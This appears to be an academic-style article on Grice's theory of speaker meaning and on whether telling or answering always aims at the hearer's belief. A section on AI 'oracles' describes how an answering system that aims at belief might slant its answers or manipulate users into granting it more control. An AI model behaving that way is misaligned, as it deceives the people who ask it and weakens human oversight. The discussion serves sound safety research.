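# Communicative intention and the hearer's belief: does asserting something, or answering a question, always aim at being believed?

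## Assertion, telling and the argument that every answer aims at belief

To assert something is to claim that it is so, whether or not anyone believes the claim. A neighbour who says that the bins go out on Tuesday makes an assertion, and so does a child who says that whales are fish. Speakers usually want others to believe what they assert, and philosophers of language have long disagreed about whether that wish is part of the act or only tends to accompany it. The best-known case for making it part of the act comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice, whose 1957 article "Meaning" analyses what it is for a speaker to mean something. On his account, a speaker who tells you something intends you to believe it, partly because you recognise that intention. His critics have answered that a speaker need only want to be understood, or that asserting is a way of taking responsibility for a claim,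 or that a rule makes an utterance an assertion whatever the speaker hopes to achieve.

The dispute has recently become a practical one, because some AI safety researchers want to build machines that answer questions and have no goals about what happens afterwards. If Grice is right about telling, a machine that gives useful answers seems bound to have at least the goal that the person who asked believes them.

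### Content and force

A guard says to a passenger, "The station is closed." A second passenger asks, "Is the station closed?" A third says to her husband, "Suppose the station is closed. Then we'll need the bus." All three utterances concern the proposition that the station is closed, which philosophers call their *content*. They differ in *force*, which is what the speaker does with the content. The guard asserts it, the second passenger asks about it and the third supposes it. Only the guard has claimed that the station is closed, so only the guard has made a mistake if it turns out to be open.

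The German logician Gottlob Frege and the American philosopher C. S. Peirce both insisted on this separation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*. Frege's argument uses sentences containing "if". Someone who asserts "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" but does not assert that it is raining, and may have no opinion on whether it is.

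Uttering a declarative sentence is not enough to make an assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of a person who tests a microphone in a windowless room by saying "It's raining" when it happens to be raining outside. The person has said something true but has not asserted anything. Even when a speaker clearly means the words seriously, their force can remain unclear. "You'll be more punctual in the future" could be a prediction, an order or a threat.

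### What a speaker does in saying something

The philosopher J. L. Austin gave this area most of its vocabulary in *How To Do Things with Words*. He distinguished the act of uttering meaningful words from the *illocutionary act*, which is what a speaker does *in* saying them, such as asserting, asking, warning or promising. He distinguished both from *perlocutionary effects*, which are the effects a speaker produces *by* saying the words, intentionally or not, on a listener's feelings, thoughts or actions.

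In *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, Strawson (1964) gives the example of somebody who says to a skater, "The ice over there is very thin." In the right setting, the speaker has thereby warned the skater, and warning is an illocutionary act. The skater may then become frightened, turn back, and come to believe that the ice is thin, which are all perlocutionary effects. Much of the later argument depends on belief being one of these effects. Asserting is an illocutionary act, being believed is one of its possible effects, and Grice's critics doubt that an illocutionary act must always aim at a perlocutionary effect.

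A rough test for distinguishing the two is whether saying that you are performing the act can be enough to perform it. Saying "I hereby warn you" can be enough to warn someone, but saying "I hereby persuade you" never persuades anyone, because persuasion depends on what happens in the hearer's mind.

Austin thought, though, that illocutionary acts do require something from the hearer, which he called "the securing of uptake". *Uptake* is the hearer's understanding of what the speaker said and of which act the speaker was performing. (Strawson, who reports the doctrine, adds that it needs some qualification.) If the skater has headphones on and hears nothing, the speaker has tried to warn her and failed. A few acts require more than understanding. For example, nobody can bet you $100 on an election unless you accept the bet. A warning requires only understanding, so if the skater understands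 the speaker but doesn't believe the warning because she thinks the speaker is too cautious, and skates on, the speaker has still warned her.

### Telling someone, and merely asserting

Assertion, unlike telling, does not seem to need uptake. Suppose Bill says that the station is closed, thinking that Lisa is still in the room, when she has just left. Bill did not tell Lisa that the station was closed, but it seems right that he *asserted* it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion observes. "I asserted it", unlike "I told her", mentions no hearer whom the words had to reach. *Telling* is therefore asserting something to a particular hearer in order to let that hearer know it.

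Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, argues that telling someone something is an invitation to trust, which only the person invited can turn down. He uses this to explain a difference between being told something and overhearing it. Suppose a man looks as though he needs to know the time, so a woman tells him it is noon. He understands her but does not think she has given him any reason to believe it. She can fairly feel slighted unless he has some excuse, such as having just seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post. If he had only overheard her telling somebody else, ignoring what she said would not necessarily slight anyone, because she wasn't talking to him.

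He therefore distinguishes two ways in which telling can go wrong. If the man doesn't hear, or doesn't grasp what she is trying to do, she hasn't told him anything. If he understands and simply distrusts her, she has told him, but the act has not achieved its point. For Hinchman, the point is that the speaker intends the hearer to gain an *entitlement* to believe, just by recognising that intention. He calls his analysis "quasi-Gricean" because Grice's speaker intends the hearer to form the belief itself.

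Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, similarly distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. A detective who accepts a suspect's story because phone records confirm it believes the statement but may not believe the suspect. On Moran's view, a person who tells you something takes responsibility openly for its truth, which gives you a different kind of reason to believe it than the phone records do.

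Answering a question looks much more like telling than like Bill's remark to an empty room. The asker has turned to someone and wants to be told something, and whoever answers is addressing the asker.

### Aiming at a belief

A speaker has a *belief aim* when one of their goals is for a hearer to come to believe something. Two weaker conditions are easy to confuse with this one, because in all three someone speaks and someone else ends up with a belief.

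A speaker can cause a belief without aiming at it. A woman on a train says into her phone that the café on Mill Street has closed. The stranger in the seat behind overhears her without her knowledge, believes her, and has lunch somewhere else.

A speaker can also foresee a belief without aiming at it. A hospital clerk tells a patient that the wait for her operation is eleven weeks. He knows that her husband, who is sitting next to her, will conclude that the hospital is badly run. The clerk isn't trying to bring this about, and he would give the same figure even if the husband weren't going to draw that conclusion.

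A father wants his daughter to believe that there is no wasp in the tent, so he tells her there isn't one. When she doesn't believe him, he says it again more slowly, shakes out the sleeping bags, and hands her the torch so that she can look for herself. His further attempts are evidence that he aims at her belief, because they show that he counts her disbelief as a failure. The woman on the train, by contrast, never learns whether the stranger believed her, and the clerk would have no reason to try again even after learning that the husband drew no conclusion.

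A single utterance therefore seldom shows whether the speaker aimed to be believed. "There's no wasp in the tent" could come from a father who wants to be believed or from a brother who doesn't care what his sister thinks. To tell them apart, one has to know what each would have said or done had the hearer been different.

Assertion may also "aim at" belief in a looser sense, in that producing belief is the characteristic aim of this kind of act, much as helping a creature to fly is the characteristic role of wings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on speech acts makes this comparison and adds that some winged creatures don't fly and that people sometimes assert things without trying to make anybody believe them. From here on, "belief aim" means a particular speaker's aim of producing belief on a particular occasion. What assertions are generally for isn't enough to establish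 that a speaker has such an aim.

### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the argument that every useful answer aims at belief runs as follows.

1. To give a useful answer is to tell the asker something.
2. To tell someone that *p* is to intend that they believe *p* by recognising that intention.
3. So a system that gives useful answers has its asker's beliefs as a goal.
4. Whatever has that goal has reason to choose its words by whether they produce the belief.

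Step 1 rests on what people want from answers. Someone who asks when the last train leaves wants to know when it leaves, and an answer that leaves them still not knowing is no use to them. To tell a person something is to let them know it by addressing them.

Step 2 applies Grice's analysis of meaning to telling. Grice did not set out to define assertion, but his conditions convert easily into a definition. On this definition, a speaker who asserts *p* intends the hearer to believe *p*, to notice this intention, and to believe *p* partly because they notice it. An intention that is meant to work through the hearer's recognising it is a *communicative intention*.

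Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 only if two assumptions hold. The first is that intending a hearer to believe something means having that belief as a goal, in the sense in which the father in the tent has such a goal and the hospital clerk does not. The second is that "telling" means the same thing when a machine does it as when a person does.

Step 4 adds everyday reasoning about means and ends. Suppose a patient asks a system whether a mole on her arm is dangerous, and the accurate reply is that it is probably harmless, though about one in fifty like it are not. Suppose she also disregards any statement containing "probably" but believes flat statements. Her habit gives a system that aims only to be accurate no reason to drop the "probably", but it gives a system that aims to make her believe the mole is harmless a reason to say just "It's harmless". Other reasons, including honesty,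 might well outweigh this one. Step 4 claims only that the reason exists and that it depends on what the asker will believe as well as on what is true.

### Why the designers of answering systems would worry

An *answering system* is a machine whose only output is answers to questions. In the AI safety literature the usual word is "oracle", a name that LessWrong's *Oracle AI* page credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine that can only answer has few ways to do damage, but Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly confined one can affect the world through its answers. A sufficiently capable system with goals of its own might talk its users into giving it more control. They add that weak versions of the problem already exist in news aggregators that show readers whatever reinforces their existing views.

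Nobody proposes to remove the influence altogether. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to inform them and so to move them. He worries about any discretion the system has over which answer to give. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, distinguish a system that forecasts what its own answers will bring about from one that chooses its answers in order to bring something about. This distinction closely matches the one between the clerk and the father. They want a "disinterested" predictor, which does the forecasting and has no stake in the outcome.

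Steps 3 and 4 threaten this. What an asker believes is a fact about the world, so a system that aims at belief has a stake in how the world turns out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier proposal for a non-agentic system of this kind, treats an oracle's influence on its users' decisions as a concern if the oracle has any real-world goals. If step 3 is true, every useful oracle has such a goal simply because it is useful, and according to step 4 that goal affects how the oracle words each answer. Stuart Armstrong describes a practical form of the difficulty in a post also titled *Oracle AI*. If designers hold an oracle to strict accuracy, it may give useless answers, but if they judge it by its users' reactions, it may learn to manipulate those users.

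Step 2 is the main philosophical claim in the argument, and sections 2 to 6 test it. Section 2 sets out Grice's analysis and the repairs that he and others made to it, and section 3 collects assertions whose speakers neither expect nor want to be believed. Sections 4 to 6 take up rival accounts, which replace the intended belief with the hearer's understanding (section 4), a commitment that the speaker takes on (section 5), or a norm that governs the act (section 6). Section 7 tests step 1 for machines by asking whether a chatbot that produces an answer tells anybody anything. One reason for doubt, given in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), is that current engineering makes it hard to attribute communicative intentions to such systems at all. Section 8 tests step 3 by asking whether training might give a system the aim of being believed, even if nothing in the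 nature of telling does. Section 9 tests steps 3 and 4 against designs that try to get useful answers from a system with no stake in being believed, and section 10 returns to the argument as a whole.

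## Grice's analysis of meaning something

Step 2 of the argument comes from Grice's (1957) *Meaning*, a paper about the verb "mean". Grice wanted to know what separates telling somebody something from other ways of getting them to believe it. He worked by proposing a condition, finding a case it wrongly included, and adding another condition to exclude that case.

### Spots and bells

English speakers use "mean" in two senses, which Grice calls *natural* and *nonnatural* meaning. "Those spots mean measles" is an example of natural meaning. A doctor who says it can't add "but he hasn't got measles", because if the spots mean measles then the patient has it, and nobody meant anything *by* the spots. "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full" is an example of nonnatural meaning. A passenger can add that the bus isn't full and the conductor has made a mistake, and the conductor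 did mean something by the rings. Nonnatural meaning covers words, the bus bell and many gestures, including some that rest on no convention.

The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson held, roughly, that the bell differs from the spots because people have learned to respond to it. On his account, a sign has meaning if hearers tend to form some attitude in response to it, speakers tend to use it because they have that attitude, and both tendencies come from conditioning that goes with using the sign to communicate. Grice's counterexample is a tail coat. Men tend to put one on when they think they are going to a dance, and people who see a man put one on tend to conclude that he is going to a dance. They have learned to draw that conclusion, but putting on a tail coat doesn't mean "I am going to a dance". Stevenson could insist that the conditioning has to come from using the coat to communicate,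 but then he would be explaining meaning by communication, without explaining what communication is.

Telling someone that Jones is an athlete also tends to make them believe that Jones is tall, but the speaker didn't mean that Jones is tall. A theory about general tendencies also doesn't explain what a speaker means on a particular occasion, which may differ from what the words usually mean. Grice suspected that what a sign means in general should be explained by what people mean by it on particular occasions, rather than the reverse. So he set out to analyse *speaker meaning*, which is what a speaker means by an utterance on a particular occasion.

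### Three conditions

Grice first suggests that a speaker means something by an utterance if they intend it to produce a belief in somebody. But a man might leave an acquaintance's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will think the acquaintance did it. He intends to produce a belief, but he hasn't meant by the handkerchief that the acquaintance is the murderer, and he hasn't told the detective so. Grice therefore adds that the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise the intention. The man with the handkerchief intends the detective not to recognise it, since his plan fails if the detective works out that somebody planted the handkerchief.

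This analysis still counts too many cases as meaning something. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. He intends her to believe that John is dead and to recognize that he intends this. But Grice doesn't think that Herod *meant* that John was dead. He takes the same view of a child who feels faint and lets its mother see how pale it is, and of a father who leaves the china his daughter has broken lying around for his wife to find. In each case, someone deliberately lets another person know something without telling them.

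To find what is missing, Grice compares two cases. In the first, he shows Mr X a photograph of another man being far too familiar with Mrs X. In the second, he draws the same scene and shows Mr X the drawing. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident, so it hardly matters whether he recognises Grice's intention. Mr X will learn nothing about his wife from the drawing unless he takes Grice to be trying to inform him, and not just doodling. Grice means something only when he shows the drawing, because only then does Mr X's recognition of Grice's intention help to produce the belief.

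A frown seems to be a problem for this idea. People who see a frown conclude that the frowner is displeased, whether the frown is spontaneous or put on to convey displeasure, so recognising the intention seems to make no difference. Grice replies that it does make a difference once the onlooker knows that the frown is deliberate. People can frown deliberately without being displeased, as an actor might when practising in a mirror, so a deliberate frown is evidence of displeasure only if the onlooker takes it as intended to convey displeasure.

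Set out formally, a speaker S means that *p* by an utterance *u* if and only if, for some audience A, S produces *u* intending:

1. that A believe *p*;
2. that A recognise that S intends (1);
3. that this recognition be at least part of A's reason for believing *p*.

This layout draws heavily on Strawson, who separated the clauses. Grice had expressed the analysis in a single phrase, "inducing a belief by means of the recognition of this intention".

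An "utterance" here can be anything a person might mean something by, with or without words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example of a driver who flashes her headlights at you one night. You realise that she must intend you to believe that your own lights are off. She would hardly intend that unless they were off, so you take her intention as evidence that they are.

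The effect a speaker intends doesn't have to be a belief. Grice imagines getting rid of a greedy visitor by throwing a pound note out of the window. He would mean nothing by this, because the visitor would chase the money whether or not he recognised Grice's purpose. If Grice pointed to the door instead, he would mean something, because he would be relying on the visitor to see what he wanted. In the same way, a policeman means something if he stops a car by waving, but not if he stops it by standing in the road.

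If the intended effect is a belief, Grice's analysis becomes the definition of assertion behind step 2. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* interprets it this way: S asserts that *p* by uttering *u* if and only if S utters *u* with intentions (1) to (3). None of these intentions has to succeed, so the definition correctly counts Bill as asserting that the station was closed, even though Lisa had just left the room. It also counts the driver with the headlights as asserting something. Anyone who finds that odd can add that *u* must be a sentence that means *p*, but the speaker must still intend to produce a belief.

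Grice didn't suppose that speakers consciously run through these intentions, which may look implausibly elaborate for a remark about the bins, and he thought explicit plans of this kind were rare. He says we presume that people intend to convey what their words normally convey, just as we presume that they intend the normal consequences of what they do. Context settles most doubtful cases, as when a man calls for a pump at a fire and we understand that he doesn't want a bicycle pump.

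Grice thinks that a speaker who intends the hearer's recognition to help produce a belief must suppose that there is some chance of its doing so, and can't regard the belief as certain to follow whether or not the hearer recognises anything. Neale (1992), in *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, draws on Grice's later work on intention for the general constraint that nobody can speak intending to get a response that they think they have little or no hope of getting. A witness who is certain that the jury will not believe a word he says therefore can't intend them to believe him, so on this analysis he doesn't mean what he says. This result is uncomfortable, and section 3 discusses such speakers, along with Grice's own later counterexamples and the change he made to condition (1) because of them.

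### A reason to believe, and nothing further

Two details of the 1957 paper affect how much of step 4 follows from the analysis. The first is that recognising the speaker's intention has to give the hearer a *reason*, and the effect has to be in some sense within the hearer's control. Grice imagines telling a man with a peculiar constitution that a special grunt means that Grice wants him to blush. From then on, the man blushes whenever he hears the grunt and recognises the intention behind it. Grice intends the blush, and the man's recognition of that intention brings it about, but Grice doesn't think that the grunt means anything, because the recognition merely *causes* the blush.

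People can't control whether they blush, but it is less clear whether they can control what they believe. Grice points out that we talk of refusing to believe things, and he likens recognising a speaker's intention to having a motive for accepting what they say. This may exaggerate how much choice people have, since nobody standing in the rain can decide to believe that it is dry. Still, a hearer can consider whether a speaker is likely to be informed and honest, and can decline to take their word. Someone who blushes at a grunt has no similar way to withhold the blush. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the requirement with Grice's view of people as beings who freely adopt their own ends, and who value conversation partly because reasons govern it.

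So a speaker who wants to be believed can choose how to speak for reasons that have nothing to do with meaning. If a barrister discovered a pitch of voice at which jurors accept whatever they hear, he would have an excellent reason to use it. But the pitch would affect the jurors as the grunt affects the blusher, and their belief would not result from his telling them something in Grice's sense, or at least not only from that.

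The second detail is that only the speaker's *primary* intention counts towards what he means, not any further effect he wants the hearer's belief to have. Suppose a man tells his brother that the price of petrol goes up tomorrow. He wants his brother to fill the car tonight because he plans to borrow it in the morning, but he means only that petrol is going up. Grice argues that if the further effect depends solely on the hearer's belief, the speaker can't be relying on anyone's recognising that he intends that effect, so it isn't part of what he means.

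Sometimes the primary effect has more than one part. Someone who warns you about thin ice intends you to believe that the ice is thin and also to be on your guard. Strawson counts both effects as primary, since seeing that someone wants to put you on your guard can help to put you on it. Showing off is the opposite case, because noticing that a man is talking to impress you tends to make you less impressed.

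This makes the belief aim in section 1's argument narrow. Someone who tells you that *p* has, simply as a teller, a goal about whether you believe *p* and no goal about what you do next. Most speakers also have other goals, like the man who wants to borrow the car, but those come from the speaker's situation and can't be derived from the analysis of telling.

### Hidden intentions

Strawson showed that someone can satisfy all three conditions without telling anybody anything. In Neale's version of the case, your friend is about to buy a house that you believe is full of rats, and you would rather not say so outright. You let some rats loose in the house while he is watching you. You know that he is watching, but he doesn't know that you know. He won't take these rats as evidence of an infestation, since he saw you release them, but he will reason that you are trying to make him think the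 house has rats, and that you wouldn't do that unless it did. You intend him to believe that the house has rats, to recognise that you intend this, and to believe it for that reason. But you haven't told him so, and he doesn't think you have tried to, because as far as he knows you think you are alone.

People do behave like this. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Relevance*, describe a woman, Mary, who wants Peter to mend her hair-drier but doesn't want to ask. She takes it to pieces and leaves the pieces lying about, as though she were mending it herself. She expects him to realize that she staged this to let him know she needs help, but not to realize that she expected him to work that out. The advantage for Mary is that if he does nothing, he hasn't refused, because she never asked.

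Strawson's remedy was a fourth intention, that the hearer should recognise the second one. Your friend in the house fails to recognise it, so the case no longer counts as meaning something. But Strawson could not prove that four intentions were enough, and the philosopher Stephen Schiffer showed how to construct a counterexample to each new clause by adding a further layer of concealment.

Schiffer's cases involve getting someone to leave a room. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, Alice is playing the piano when Bob walks in, and she wants him to leave but doesn't want to say so. She sings "Moon Over Miami" in a raucous voice that she knows he dislikes. She wants Bob to think she is relying on the noise to drive him out, but she is actually relying on him to leave because he can see that he isn't wanted. All three of Grice's conditions hold, with leaving in place of believing,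 but Alice is hiding the third intention. The pound note example works the same way if the greedy visitor is also proud. The host pretends to rely on the visitor's greed but actually relies on him to leave because he can see that the host wants him to go. We could also require that Bob recognise the third intention.

A few days later he interrupts her again, and this time she sings "Tipperary". She has arranged for a friend to warn Bob that she will pretend to rely on the noise while really relying on him to see that he isn't wanted. So Bob recognises what she is relying on, as she intends, and the new requirement is satisfied. But he thinks he has seen through her. She is still concealing her intention that he recognise what she is relying on, and she still hasn't told him to leave. Schiffer claimed that one could go on constructing such cases for ever, because a speaker can have whatever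 intention the latest clause adds and hide it from the hearer.

### Stopping the regress

Nobody in this literature doubts that the intentions involved in telling have to be out in the open, but it is hard to say so without requiring speakers to have infinitely many intentions. Grice considered ending the series of intentions at some point, on the ground that any further ones would be too complicated for anybody to have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he had doubts about this himself. No one can say where that point is, and whether someone meant something would depend on how many layers of deceit people can follow.

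Grice preferred a prohibition, which he added in 1969. The speaker must not intend the hearer's reasoning to rely on a step while also intending the hearer to think that the speaker intends otherwise. Alice breaks this rule with "Moon Over Miami", because she relies on Bob's seeing that he isn't wanted but intends him to think that she is relying on something else. Neale adopts the idea in his own reconstruction, roughly as a ban on intending to deceive the hearer about the intentions that make up one's meaning.

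Schiffer instead required the speaker and hearer to have *common knowledge*, also called *mutual knowledge*, of the speaker's intention. If you and I sit facing each other across a table with a candle on it, I know that the candle is there, you know that I know, I know that you know that I know, and so on without end. The examples of your friend in the house and Bob at the piano don't meet this requirement. Grice worried that it only replaced an endless series of intentions with an endless series of pieces of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that nobody has to hold the whole series in mind. It is enough that we both learned about the candle in a certain way, and that anyone who learns about it in that way can tell that the other has too. From there either of us can work out as many further levels as we need. Sperber and Wilson still think that mutual knowledge is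 no more psychologically plausible than an infinity of intentions.

A fourth proposal makes the intention refer to itself. Recanati (1986), in *On Defining Communicative Intentions*, sets out a version in which the communicative intention includes the intention that the hearer recognise *that very intention*, the whole of it. This disposes of all the hidden-intention cases together, because anything the speaker concealed would be a part of the intention that they didn't want the hearer to recognise. It is also close to what Grice first wrote. His phrase in 1957 was "the recognition of this intention", and he remarked that it seemed to involve a paradox but didn't. (Recanati's speaker intends to supply a reason to believe something, and need not intend the belief itself. That is a separate change, and the self-reference would work without it.)

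Sperber and Wilson object that nobody could grasp an intention that refers to itself. Understanding a reference to a thought often involves replacing the reference with the thought. If Peter believes what Mary said, and Mary said that it is raining, we can replace "what Mary said" and conclude that Peter believes it is raining. The same replacement in a self-referring intention gives an intention that the hearer recognise the intention that the hearer recognise the intention, and so on, in a formula too long for any mind to hold. Recanati replies that we can often understand a reference to a thought without spelling the thought out. I can understand that Peter believes what Mary said without knowing what she said. Recanati also borrows an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn, in which a lover wants the beloved to know everything about him, including that he wants this. The wish is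 easy to understand, although a complete list of what the beloved is to know would never end. Even so, Recanati prefers to do without self-referring intentions where possible.

Grice's prohibition looks like the least demanding of the four repairs. It requires only that a certain kind of intention be absent, and people can easily lack a complicated intention that they have never thought of. But it seems ad hoc, and Schiffer doubted whether it could handle his more intricate cases. The choice of repair makes little difference to step 2, because the analysis can keep the intended belief under any of them.

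### An open aim that the hearer can refuse

When the father in section 1 told his daughter that there was no wasp in the tent, he intended her to believe it on his word. When he handed her the torch, he still intended her to believe it, but, like Herod, he was letting her see for herself. On Grice's analysis, a speaker who means something intends the hearer's belief to come at least partly from recognising that intention and treating it as a reason to believe. The hearer can recognise the intention and remain unconvinced.

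Some philosophers who otherwise sympathise with Grice would drop this restriction. Neale points out that someone can say "I can speak in a squeaky voice" in a squeaky voice. The voice proves the claim regardless of the speaker's intentions, but the speaker surely meant what he said. Recanati has a similar case in which he calls "I am here" to a friend who has lost him in a crowd, intending the sound of his voice to show her where he is. Both allow that Herod communicated, or meant, that John was dead. Sperber and Wilson (2015), in *Beyond Speaker's Meaning*, go further and argue that a theory of communication has to cover far more than Grice's three clauses do. These examples count against condition (3) as a requirement on everything we would call meaning. They matter less for ordinary answers, because somebody who asks a stranger when the last train leaves usually has only the stranger's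 word to go on.

The restriction excludes many kinds of manipulation from telling, including planting a handkerchief and what Mary does with the hair-drier. Strawson also excludes insinuation, since a person who insinuates wants the hearer only to suspect the intention, and so couldn't openly admit to it. The barrister's magic pitch is excluded because it gives the jurors no reason for belief. But the restriction determines only what counts as telling, so a speaker can still use these methods while telling somebody something. A salesman can tell you that a car has had one owner and also lower his voice so that it feels like a confidence. He meets Grice's conditions for meaning what he says, and lowering his voice is something extra.

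A plain lie also satisfies these conditions. A seller who says that the roof was repaired last year, knowing that it wasn't, intends the buyer to believe it, intends the buyer to see that he intends this, and relies on the buyer to take his word as a reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosophers Kent Bach and Robert Harnish asked why Grice should exclude elaborate deceptions but not ordinary lies. One answer is that the liar hides what he thinks about the roof but is open about wanting the buyer to believe him, whereas Alice hides part of what she is trying to do to Bob. An analysis of telling also has to cover lies, since people tell each other lies.

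Grice's analysis also has to count slanted truths and overconfident answers as cases of meaning something. The patient in section 1 ignored any statement that contained "probably". A doctor who knows this might tell her flatly that the mole is harmless, since she will believe nothing weaker. He does not hide that he wants her to believe him, or how he hopes to bring that about. She recognises his intention and takes it as a reason to believe him.

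## Assertions made with no aim of being believed

An examiner asks when the Battle of Waterloo took place, and a candidate says "1815". The candidate means that it took place in 1815, and it seems natural to say that he has asserted it. But he isn't trying to make the examiner believe it, since examiners don't rely on candidates to learn dates.

Grice raised this case and five others against his own analysis in "Utterer's Meaning and Intentions" (1969). In all six, a speaker seems to mean that something is so, although at least one of the three conditions from 1957 fails. Step 2 of the argument relies on those conditions, so it matters whether Grice could repair them and how his repair affected the intended belief.

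### Six awkward cases

Condition (1) requires the speaker to intend that the hearer believe *p*. Much of the trouble with it arises because Grice wrote of *producing* a belief in the hearer, and a speaker cannot produce a belief that the hearer already has.

The candidate doesn't meet condition (1) because he assumes that the examiner's opinion about Waterloo doesn't depend on anything he says. Conditions (2) and (3) are about the hearer recognising the intention in condition (1), so he doesn't meet them either.

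A mother tells her child that it's no good denying that he broke the window, and the child says, "Yes, I did." He knows that she already thinks so, but she wants to hear him say it. Condition (1) fails again, because he has no belief left to produce in her.

Condition (1) fails in two conversations where the hearer already believes what the speaker says. In the first, a man believes that a girl's name is Rose but can't remember it, and his friend says "Rose". In the second, two people are reviewing the facts before making a decision, and one of them says that the lease ends in June and the buyer wants to move in May, which both of them knew already.

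A speaker who draws the conclusion of an argument usually wants the hearer to believe it and to see that he wants this. But condition (3) fails, because he expects the hearer to accept the conclusion because of the premises, not because he intends it. A mathematics teacher, for example, would think a lesson had gone badly if the class accepted the last line of a proof because she evidently wanted them to.

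In Grice's last case, a countersuggestible man thinks that an acquaintance is almost always wrong, or can't bear to agree with him. The acquaintance knows this and tells him, "My mother thinks very highly of you," so that the man will conclude that she thinks badly of him. Grice was somewhat inclined to say that the acquaintance still *meant* that his mother thinks highly of the man. If so, condition (1) fails completely, since the acquaintance intends the man to believe the opposite.

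### Bringing a belief to mind

Grice's first reply was to replace belief with *activated belief*, which is believing something and also having it in mind. A hearer can lack an activated belief because he doesn't believe the thing or because he isn't thinking of it. So someone who reminds a hearer of a name and someone who tells him the name for the first time both want him to have an activated belief, but the hearer who is reminded already has the belief and only needs to bring it to mind.

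This restores condition (1) for reminding and for reviewing facts, but now condition (3) fails. Hearing the word "Rose" is enough to bring the name back, so the man doesn't need to treat his friend's intention as a reason for anything. The sight of a rose bush might have worked as well. Grice considered requiring condition (3) only when the speaker is trying to supply a missing belief, and waiving it when the speaker is only directing the hearer's attention.

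That works, but it's a little awkward. Suppose two people ask for the girl's name, one who has forgotten it and one who never knew it, and the friend answers both with a single "Rose". He has to meet condition (3) for one of them but not the other, although he seems to mean the same thing to both.

Activated belief doesn't help with the other four cases either. The examiner has the date in mind while marking, and the mother is thinking mostly about the window. The mathematics teacher still relies on her premises, and the acquaintance still doesn't want the countersuggestible man to believe what he says.

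### Believing that the speaker believes it

Grice's other reply was more radical. When you take someone's word for something, you normally conclude first that they think it is true, and then that it is true. Grice proposed that the speaker directly intends only the first of these beliefs. A speaker S who means that *p* then intends:

1. that the audience A think that S thinks that *p*;
2. that A recognise that S intends (1);
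3. that this recognition be at least part of A's reason for thinking that S thinks that *p*.

Some speakers also intend the hearer to come to think that *p* as a result of thinking that the speaker thinks so. Grice called their utterances *protreptic*, from a Greek word for urging someone towards something. If the speaker only wants to show what he thinks, the utterance is purely *exhibitive*.

Grice illustrated the difference with one sentence, "The Battle of Waterloo was fought in 1815." When a schoolmaster says it to pupils who have never heard the date, the utterance is protreptic, because he wants them to believe it on his word. When an examinee says it, the utterance is exhibitive, because he wants the examiner to think that he believes it. A schoolmaster may also say it in a revision class, where the pupils already believe it. All three speakers mean that the battle took place in 1815,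 and it would be strange if the sentence's meaning changed with the setting. The revised conditions are attractive partly because they are meant to capture what the three cases have in common.

The table shows how far each reply gets with the six cases.

| Case | 1957 condition that fails | Activated belief | Belief about the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinee | (1) | Doesn't help | Works |
| Confessing child | (1) | Doesn't help | Needs a further change |
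| Reminding | (1) | Works if (3) is waived | Works |
| Reviewing facts | (1) | Works if (3) is waived | Works only with activated belief added |
| Conclusion of an argument | (3) | Doesn't help | Works |
| Countersuggestible man | (1) | Doesn't help | Works |

The case of the countersuggestible man is the neatest success. The acquaintance needs him to think that the compliment is sincere, because he can only react against an opinion he thinks the acquaintance holds. Even if the mathematics teacher's premises prove her conclusion, her class can still learn from her that she accepts it, because the premises don't prove that she does.

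The revision class is a harder case. The pupils already know that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815, and they know that their schoolmaster knows it. Grice could say that the schoolmaster wants to activate their belief that he thinks the battle took place then. But this would be a peculiar aim, because he wants them to think about Waterloo and probably doesn't mind whether they think about him.

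The case of the confessing child is harder to explain, because his mother already thinks that he thinks he broke the window. Grice suggested that the child might intend her to think that he is willing to say so, or that he is no longer willing to pretend otherwise. The first suggestion uses the notion of saying something, which itself needs explaining. The second avoids this problem, but the intended belief is then about what the child will do next, which is not the belief required by either the 1957 analysis or the revised version.

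A speaker can use exhibitive utterances to deceive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a crime boss secretly believes that one of his henchmen is a police informant. He tells the henchman that there are no informants in his organisation. The boss can hardly hope that an informant will believe this, but he wants the henchman to think that his boss believes it.

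Philosophers of lying have taken a similar approach. Mahon (2018), in *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying*, describes a 1977 definition by Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, on which a speaker asserts something only if he thinks the circumstances justify the hearer in believing that he accepts it. Chisholm and Feehan recognized that someone may assert a thing to a hearer who already believes it. But suppose a murderer comes to the door and asks whether your friend is at home, and he knows that you know why he is asking. If you say your friend is out, you know he has no good reason to think you are being truthful, so on their definition you haven't asserted anything and can't have lied. Some philosophers have accepted this odd conclusion, but it seems easier to give up the definition.

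Grice's revised version works somewhat better for the case of the murderer. It requires you to intend that he think you sincere, and you can intend that if you suppose there is some chance of success, perhaps because he isn't very bright.

### Nobody there to believe it

The speakers discussed so far all had a hearer, but people also mean something by their words without one, as when they write diaries, put up notices, rehearse speeches or make notes to clear their heads.

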